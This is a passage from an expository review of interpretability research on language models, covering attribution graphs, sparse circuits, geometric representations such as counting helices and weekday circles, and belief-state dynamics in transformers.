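A separate path estimates the size of the answer. When the experimenters suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the size was about right.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

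Some failures come from the error terms, which affect later features but are themselves unexplained. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request that the user had disguised with odd spelling. The graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

Holding attention fixed also leaves out how the model chooses where to attend. When the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the right option, but not how it had picked that option. The name circuit has almost the opposite gap, since it explains where heads attend but leaves out the MLPs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs, although these are often complicated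 because several heads can work together on one task.

The graphs also normally show only active features, but inactive features can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To find this circuit, the researchers had to compare questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Finally, the replacement may reach the right answer in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. The effects were similar in direction one layer later (cosine about 0.8), but the match became much worse over many layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

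### Training a model to have simple circuits

In an ordinary model, each neuron is connected to thousands of others, so a readable circuit has to leave out most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models with few connections. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

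They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could keep the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

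One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second neuron to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A list of features might include "nesting depth" without showing how the model computes it. The circuit shows that the model averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. Gao and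 colleagues confirmed that it did, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list with two. The long-list test used the whole model, so it is good evidence that the model works this way.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps to translate between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model also changed the ordinary model's output, but a similar test on another task worked less well.

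Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning image-recognition transformers made their circuits slightly larger. Circuits in the original models used 7.3 per cent of the attention heads and MLP units, and those in the pruned models used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

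A researcher who repeated the OpenAI experiments in 2026, using models trained on simple stories, also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could produce circuits that misrepresented the model. In one test, the circuit had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when", instead of "he" and "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version.

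Deleting parts of a network can create behaviour that the whole network lacks. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the logit for "when" and another subtracts 5. The two effects cancel in the whole model, but a search that keeps the first unit and deletes the second will produce a circuit that strongly predicts "when".

Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

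The most serious evidence came from a task where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The search for circuits used only sentences where one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits relied on this shortcut, so they could not explain the model's success.

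These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had found that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance, but they accept that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which any two activities with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable.

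### Retrained models and new prompts

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another with the same design. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small language models from different random starts. They matched each attention head to the head in another copy with the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.7 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least consistent, especially in deeper models. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads more consistent with almost no loss of performance.

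The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did. Bali and colleagues measured the two in different ways, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the result makes sense if each copy divides similar work differently among its heads.

Their largest model had only 12 layers, and evidence from larger models is mixed. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found a few heads that directly affected the choice of name, but some did not attend to either name. Ameisen and colleagues found the same overall structure for addition in Haiku and a smaller, 18-layer model.

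Repeating the search can give a different circuit even in the same model. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched a model of protein sequences five times. Of the 180 attention heads found in any circuit, 149 were in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons found in any circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a more stable search for image classifiers, whose circuits overlap by more than 0.95 between runs, so some of the variation comes from the search method. But even a stable search could return the same wrong circuit every time.

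Circuits can also vary between prompts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes using this variation as a measure of the model, reasoning that one circuit for a whole family of problems should generalise better than many separate ones. In attribution graphs, however, some of the variation may come from the feature dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. If this was feature splitting, the model may still have used the same mechanism for all twelve.

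*CircuitSteer* (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B twice for a circuit behind sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using a different set of example prompts each time. Of all the connections in either circuit, 58 per cent were in both. But the steering directions calculated from the two circuits' features were almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.97, and reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Averaging over many features had hidden the differences between the circuits. Either direction could be used to reduce sycophancy, but explaining how the model produces it would still require knowing which connections are real.

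## Does the geometry of activity explain language models better than separate features?

The two circuits for sycophancy suggest that a pattern across many features can be more stable than the individual features. Some researchers therefore start from the shape of a model's activity. When a model represents a quantity such as the time of year, the states for different values may lie along a curve in state space, and separate features may be just sections of that curve.

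### Counting characters

Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and language models learn to end the lines in the right places. To do this, a model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and judge whether the next word will fit. This is hard because the model isn't given the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They replaced the line breaks in prose passages with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was usually breaking the lines correctly.

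They started with an attribution graph and found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far in the line. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and for most counts, two features are active. Each feature has a tuning curve much like a place cell's.

The experimenters then averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among these 150 averages, which lie in order along a single twisting curve. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. The ten features' directions are spaced out along it, and mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce the points between them, apart from slight kinks.

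Two interventions suggest that Haiku uses this part of its activity. Removing the subspace that contains the curve made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The second intervention used a prompt that had 50-character lines and stopped 42 characters into one. Haiku broke the line there because the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop. Replacing the activity in the six dimensions with the average for a different character count could change whether Haiku broke the line.

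### Turning one curve against another

To detect that a line is nearly full, Haiku has to compare the character count with the line width. It stores the width of each finished line at the line break that ends it, along another curve. An attention head computes how strongly to attend to an earlier token by transforming both tokens' vectors and taking their inner product. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the earlier line break when only a few characters remain in the current line.

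A circle shows why this works. Suppose the model places a count of *i* at the angle *θi* and a width of *k* at the angle *θk*. The inner product of the two points is

(cos *θi*, sin *θi*) · (cos *θk*, sin *θk*) = cos *θ*(*k* − *i*)

If the head first rotates the count by *θε*, the product becomes cos *θ*(*k* − *i* − *ε*), which is largest when exactly *ε* characters remain, whatever the line width. A head could not do this if the model stored each number as a distance along a single axis, because the product would then be *ik*. That product is 2,100 both for 42 characters in a line of 50, where 8 remain, and for 30 characters in a line of 70, where 40 remain.

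One circle is not precise enough. If it covers 150 characters in one turn, each character takes up only 2.4 degrees, and missing the target by five characters lowers the product only from 1 to 0.98. A second circle that turns five times as fast makes the match more precise.

| Characters away from the target | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
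| 15 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The fast circle repeats every 30 characters, and the slow one keeps those repeats from looking like exact matches. Together the two circles take up four dimensions, where the count traces a rippling curve. Haiku's curve ripples too, and the similarity between its states falls with distance and then partly recovers, as in the last row. Gurnee and colleagues showed that this happens whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions.

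Haiku uses several of these heads with different offsets. One head produces about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of three heads distinguishes every distance in the relevant range. The counting is also split among heads. In the first layer, each head's output lies nearly on a straight line and only the sum of several heads is curved, so someone who studied one head at a time would not have found the curve.

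In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. If these are the axes of a graph, the words that do not fit all lie on one side of a diagonal, so a weighted sum with a cut-off can determine whether a line break is needed. On real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions separated places that needed a break from those that did not with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

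### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as dual descriptions of the same thing. The strengths of the ten features determine a position on the curve, and vice versa. A head's behaviour can also be described in both ways. If count and width each had ten features, it could be written as 100 interactions between those features or as one rotation with one offset. They call the added complexity of the longer description a "complexity tax".

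On this account, the features are accurate, and the argument for geometry is that it is simpler. But the researchers found the features before the geometry. They had first tried probing and patching the model without features, and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. For instance, they had not thought to separate the width of the line from the count, or expected the model to store the width only at line breaks.

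The experimenters also used their knowledge of the heads to interfere with the model's predictions. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the characters "@@" in records of changes to computer code. When the experimenters inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminium, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. This supports their account of the heads, but the experiment came from watching where the heads attend and didn't use the shape of the curve.

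### The same curve in open models

Few people outside Anthropic can inspect Haiku, so others looked for the curve in models whose weights are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports it in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance of the average states. The signal was weak in GPT-2, which is also bad at predicting line breaks. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7 per cent of them correctly, while a Pythia model about a quarter of its size managed 63.8 per cent, so the training text seems to matter more than model size.

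T-Tech did not intervene on the models, and some of the helix could come from principal component analysis, which tends to turn anything that changes smoothly over a range into waves that fit the range. The curve in the stronger models makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character length of the lines in the test.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities removed the three dimensions containing the curve from layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's line breaks became much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. The model therefore depends on this subspace to place line breaks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the helical shape matters, because it removed the whole subspace.

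### Around the week or straight across it

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They tested the circle's role by replacing the model's activity with positions on the circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked whether such shapes also predict what a model does at points between the known values.

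They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activity in layer 28 over all the questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a smooth loop through the seven averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop because when the answer is Friday, the model gives Thursday and Saturday a little probability too. They compared the distances between pairs of days in the activity with those in the output probabilities, and repeated the procedure for months, letters and people's ages.

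| Concept | Correlation between output distance and distance along the activity curve | Correlation between output distance and straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering is a more demanding test. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the model's activity is to be moved from Monday to Thursday. The straight path passes close to the centre. At its midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday are each 0.81 away, only slightly nearer than Monday and Thursday at 0.97, so the activity does not clearly represent any day. Halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday are each only 0.45 away.

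Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activity with 50 successive points along each kind of path. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words that were not days sometimes had more probability than any single day. Across the four tasks, the straight paths took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range as the curved paths did.

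They also chose a smooth path through the outputs and searched for activity that would produce it. On a scale where 1 means that a path follows the activity curve exactly, the paths they found scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for straight lines. Since the search had no information about the curve, this is better evidence than the correlations that the curve matters to the output.

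These results have direct consequences for steering, which usually means adding a fixed direction to a model's activity. They reveal less about how the model finds its answers, because by layer 28 of 32, Llama 3.1 8B has nearly finished, and the states on the loop stand for answers it has already worked out.

### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

If a model stores weekdays on a circle, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could use the same three features to represent every day. SAE features have strengths that cannot be negative, so two directions are not enough to reach every point on a circle, but three directions 120 degrees apart are. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the term "capture" for cases where a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape. The SAE could instead have one feature for each day, which they call "shattering",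 an extreme form of tiling.

The sparsity penalty favours shattering. If each day's state has a length of 1, a dictionary with a separate feature for each of the seven days represents each state with one feature at strength 1. With three shared features, the total strength averages about 1.64, because most days fall between two directions and use both. An SAE with a large enough dictionary therefore incurs a smaller penalty with the seven features, even though the three describe the circle more compactly.

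Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four features at a time. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces. With many more, they produced what the researchers call dilution, in which many partly redundant features are active at each point and no small group of features accounts for the whole shape.

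They found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B too. Five kinds of SAE all needed many more features than a curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, some features fired for a particular decade and others for years with the same last digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature. One feature, labelled as cold weather, covers one end of the curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat, covers the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone who read them separately might not notice that they belong to the same scale.

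This could explain some of the instability of SAE features, since there may be many equally good ways to tile a curve, as there were to cover a plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data. But Haiku's counting features seem more stable. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. They suspect that the start of the line anchors the first feature and the others follow from it. Weekdays lie on a circle, which has no starting point, so their tiling may be more arbitrary than that of character counts, though nobody has compared the two directly.

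Bhalla and colleagues recovered whole shapes from a dictionary by grouping features that tend to fire together or exclude each other, adjusting for how often each one fires. Features that each cover part of a curve exclude each other when they are far apart on it, and their directions need not be similar. The method found the curves for temperature and colour without being given examples, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the grouping is less reliable when features have mixed meanings, and the researchers regard it as a workaround until methods exist that look for shapes directly.

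### Adding on several circles at once

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later turning 14 into February. It does not use the obvious method of starting at August and going halfway round the circle of months.

They showed this by copying activity from one question into another. When they copied the relevant part of layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the same part from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. When the model got a month question wrong, the copied activity still contained the right sum 63 per cent of the time, so many of its mistakes come from turning the sum back into a month.

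The model does use circles for the addition, but they represent ordinary numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Angle for the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
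| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 and so on |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54 and so on |

In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of this computation, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. When the experimenters set them to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they zeroed all the other neurons in the layer instead, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent. The neurons come in groups, one for each period. Removing the two neurons for the period of 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which are odd when the answer is even.

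These neurons are also well suited to adding angles. By a standard identity,

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

so adding angles requires products of a quantity that depends on one number and a quantity that depends on the other. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the amount to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model uses the multiplication to combine the two.

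Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow in the plane of the group's circle. The neuron's activity sets the arrow's length, and the sum of the arrows points to the answer. This closely resembles the population vector of Georgopoulos and colleagues, except that the network itself computes the sum by adding the neurons' outputs in the residual stream.

The mechanism can be described in terms of neurons or circles, and each description supplies something the other lacks. The circles explain why one of the 28 neurons fires at every tenth number. Identifying the neurons shows which parts of the model do the adding, and that the same parts are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

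The weekday and month circles have a smaller role than their shape might suggest. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of days at the word that names the starting day. At the end of the question, where the model computes its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. The loop that Wurgaft and colleagues steered along in layer 28 is therefore a product of the calculation, though it is still a good guide to controlling the output.

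### Curves that a model has but does not use

A model can represent a quantity along a curve and still compute with it along straight lines. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. The model's states for different numbers lay on a curve, but the researchers could control its answer by changing its activity along a single direction.

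They traced how the model compares the two numbers. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the activity encodes them along nearly perpendicular directions. In the plane of these directions, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where it is smaller. Some neurons in the next MLP each compare the numbers within a limited range, and neurons in the layer after that combine the results. Moving the activity around the plane changed the model's answer as this account predicts.

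Gurnee's argument that one dimension is not enough applies to an attention head that has to make the comparison itself, by multiplying. In Qwen, neurons make the comparison, so the curve is unnecessary. Haiku's last step, comparing the remaining space with the length of the next word, is similar to Qwen's method. The shape of a representation is therefore weak evidence about how a model uses it until someone finds the operation that reads it.

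Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its activity closer to perfect circles or a perfect helix, without training it on the right answers. Its answers still improved. On line breaks they improved almost as much as with ordinary training, and on months slightly more. The researchers then copied only the tidier circles or helix from the trained model into the original one.

| Task | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on geometry | Original with tidier geometry copied in |
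|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month questions answered correctly | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 37.3% |
| Average error in line breaks (characters) | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 12.9 |

Copying in a tidier version of the geometry fixed almost none of the mistakes, though it should have fixed many if the untidy geometry had been causing them. Training the geometry must also have changed other activity that matters more. In the months task, the experimenters recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions that had changed the most. The tidier geometry may have failed to help with months partly because, as found earlier, the model often has the right sum but fails to turn it into a month, and tidier numbers would not repair that later step.

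### How much of a model is curved?

One fair criticism is that "manifold" is used loosely. In mathematics it means a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough on any point. Bhalla and colleagues use it for curved, low-dimensional structures that activity appears to lie on, and admit that they chose the word partly from convention and partly from hope. Deep Manifold's *Single Token Geometry 04* objects that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves to averages and never defined the object that is supposed to produce them. Its author is promoting a rival theory, but the point about fitting is reasonable, because one can draw a smooth loop through any seven points.

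The order of the points is harder to dismiss. Only one of the 360 possible loops through seven points has the days in their usual order, so this arrangement is unlikely to be luck. The steering experiments also tested places on the curve where the experimenters had no data, and the outputs there were sensible. Neither result requires the activity to be a manifold in the strict sense.

A second worry is that much of the evidence comes from one source. The studies of steering, SAEs and addition all appear in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), the study of training on geometry has many of the same authors, and all four rely on Llama 3.1 8B. However, Anthropic and T-Tech found the counting curve independently. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found numbers arranged in helices in three models and tested by intervention how the models add with them, according to IAIFI, an American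 institute for physics and AI. In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin reproduced the six number circles of Feucht and colleagues with separate code. Goodfire's researchers have also published results that are hard to fit into a simple geometric account, such as the month circle that takes no part in the addition.

A more serious limit is the narrow range of the evidence. Researchers knew the order of dates, ages, temperatures and character counts in advance, so they could sort the states and see the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which tracks how a model's expectations change as it reads, also covers only numbers and notes that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, or answers longer than one token.

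Many facts do not seem to have a scale. Austin is the capital of Texas and Sacramento is the capital of California, but states have no natural order like that of the days of the week. For facts like these, a curve through the states would add nothing to a list of features and their connections. Even in the study of line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues used only features to describe how Haiku arrived at the word "aluminum".

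Defenders of geometry can answer that a model may impose an order where none existed. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activity came to form a bent sheet with the words in their grid positions, and moving across the sheet in one direction changed the row but not the column. The words needed no natural order because the walk gave them one, and it is not yet known whether anything similar happens with capitals. One test would be to fit a curve through the model's states for 50 capitals and steer along it. If the model's answers between two capitals were no more sensible than those from steering along a straight line, separate features would be the better description.

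## Do explanations by dynamics apply to transformers?

A recurrent network uses the same rule to update its activity each time it reads a word, so the fixed-point search of Sussillo and Barak can be applied directly to recurrent networks that process language. A transformer has no single rule of this kind, so anyone looking for attractors in a transformer must first decide what counts as a step.

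### Counting good and bad words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. The activity of single units looked indecipherable, but in their main example two or three dimensions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. They searched for fixed points of the activity when the network received no input, and found about 500 for each kind of network. In nearly every case these points lay along a single curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the activity towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The networks were mostly keeping a running count of positive and negative words on a line attractor, much as the two-unit integrator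 adds up its input.

Near a fixed point, each new word multiplies the effect of an earlier push by an eigenvalue *λ*, so the effect fades over roughly

*τ* = 1/|ln |*λ*||

words. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, *τ* was about 1,000 for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. A typical review has 175 words. By its end, the slowest direction would keep e^(−175/1000), or 84 per cent, of the first word's effect, and the next two only 17 per cent.

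The count is only part of the explanation. The linear approximation was off by about 10 per cent at each step, and these errors built up over a full review, making its classifications much less accurate than the real network's. The network scored 95.1 per cent on the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.4 for a simple classifier that ignores word order, perhaps because the network could handle phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied how networks handle such phrases, using a toy task where "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The network trained on this task had a line attractor, plus other directions in which the effect of each modifier faded.

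### What counts as a step

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the rule for a transformer's residual stream, which in short form is

**x**ₗ₊₁ = **x**ₗ + **f**ₗ(**x**ₗ)

Here **f**ₗ stands for the attention and MLP of layer *l*. Because each layer has its own weights, a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged (a fixed point) may not be a fixed point of layer 11. A transformer also doesn't have to store everything it keeps from earlier tokens in a single state, as a recurrent network does, because attention can access any earlier token.

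One way to apply dynamical explanations to transformers is to treat the layers as steps in time. An attractor would then be a state or path to which activity returns in later layers after being perturbed. Evidence against an attractor would be that the perturbation lasted or grew, or that later layers recomputed the same state from unperturbed tokens.

The other way is to treat generating text as the loop. The model produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again with the same weights. The state is now the whole text, and an attractor would be a pattern of writing that the model resumes after an interruption, such as an unrelated sentence.

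Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that their internal activity then contracts into a smaller region and keeps following the same path, even when the wording of the sentences varies. An attractor could produce this behavior, but so could copying from earlier text. To distinguish the two, researchers could interrupt the loop, deleting the earlier repetitions in some trials and keeping them in others. If the loop resumed only when the repetitions were kept, the text would be sustaining it rather than the model's internal activity.

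### Layers as time

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as time. They recorded the last token's residual stream before each attention step and each MLP, which gave 64 steps, and plotted every coordinate's value against its rate of change. The curves made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when the layers were in random order.

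These rotations are weaker evidence than the ones in motor cortex. Any value that repeatedly rises and falls will circle in one direction when plotted against its rate of change, because it moves right while the rate is positive and left while the rate is negative. The random order shows that the sequence of layers matters, but it doesn't show that one rule produces the rotations.

Fernando and Guitchounts's perturbation test is more relevant. While the model read "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", they replaced its activity at one layer with various points in the plane of the first two principal components. The activity tended to move back towards its usual path after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far away after changes at the first or last layer. However, almost no computation remains after the last layer to correct a change there. They call the dynamics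 "attractor-like", but warn that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

When Inagaki and colleagues disturbed the mouse premotor cortex, the state the activity settled into also predicted which movement the mouse made. The test on Llama compared paths in a plane, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions recovered too.

Other descriptions of movement through the layers have the same limitation. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear map relates adjacent layers almost perfectly. But each layer adds its output to its input, so some resemblance between adjacent layers is inevitable. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream* (2026) concludes that the motion from layer to layer "under-determines the computation".

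### Beliefs about a hidden source

Another line of research starts from what an ideal predictor would need to know. Suppose a source has hidden states and emits a token each time it moves between them. A predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to those hidden states, given the text so far. Bayes' rule updates this belief **η** after each token *x*:

**η**′ = **ηT**ₓ / (**ηT**ₓ**1**)

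Each entry of **T**ₓ is the probability that a source in one state emits *x* and moves to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the probabilities, so dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The update is a dynamical rule because the new belief depends only on the old belief and the new token.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that cycles endlessly through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The predictor is not given the text's starting point in the cycle.

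| Text so far | Belief that the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance of another 0 if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ⅓ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit, but a predictor that merged them would make mistakes one digit later.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states, for which the possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Using regression, they found this pattern in a plane of the model's 64-dimensional residual stream. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which text, so the regression had not imposed it. A second source emitted two random bits and then their exclusive-or, and had 36 belief states. Their full geometry appeared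 only when the researchers combined all the layers. This makes it harder to treat layers as time steps, because no single step would contain the whole state.

Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a one-layer transformer reaches nearly the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives, without applying the rule step by step. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, each pointing toward a corner of the triangle. A contribution's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x* with each token of distance, where *x* is the source's chance of moving to each of its other two states. If *x* is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and tokens one, two and three places back have relative weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The MLP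 then adjusts the total to nearly the correct belief.

On this account, a token's vote should change sign with each step of distance when *x* is above one third, because the factor is then negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail, while two heads that vote for opposite corners should succeed. The trained models matched these predictions.

Piotrowski and colleagues have therefore found much of a mechanism, but it isn't the recurrent one that the path suggests. The model's beliefs change from token to token almost as Bayes' rule requires, yet the belief at one token does not produce the belief at the next. In a one-layer model it can't, because attention reads the tokens before the MLP has finished computing the belief. Pushing the finished belief at one token would change the prediction there, but not how the model processes the rest of a fixed text. In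 the mouse hypothalamus, by contrast, a push along the line attractor had a lasting effect.

### Changing a belief

Deeper models could pass beliefs from one token to the next, because later layers can read what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models 20,000 tokens from each of 40 artificial sources. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then replaced the beliefs at the last ten tokens with beliefs from a different text. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models predicted what the new beliefs implied, about as accurately as they normally predict. Inserting a random belief instead did not move the predictions in that direction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for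 small transformers.

When Balcells and colleagues changed beliefs in early layers of the Llama and Qwen models, later layers erased the change and restored the original prediction. This resembles a return to an attractor. But the text was intact, so later layers could have inferred the belief from it again, much as one hemisphere of the mouse's premotor cortex restored the other. These experiments show that the models use the belief to predict the next token. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether information that matters only for later tokens affects the models' later predictions, and a dynamical explanation most needs evidence of that effect.

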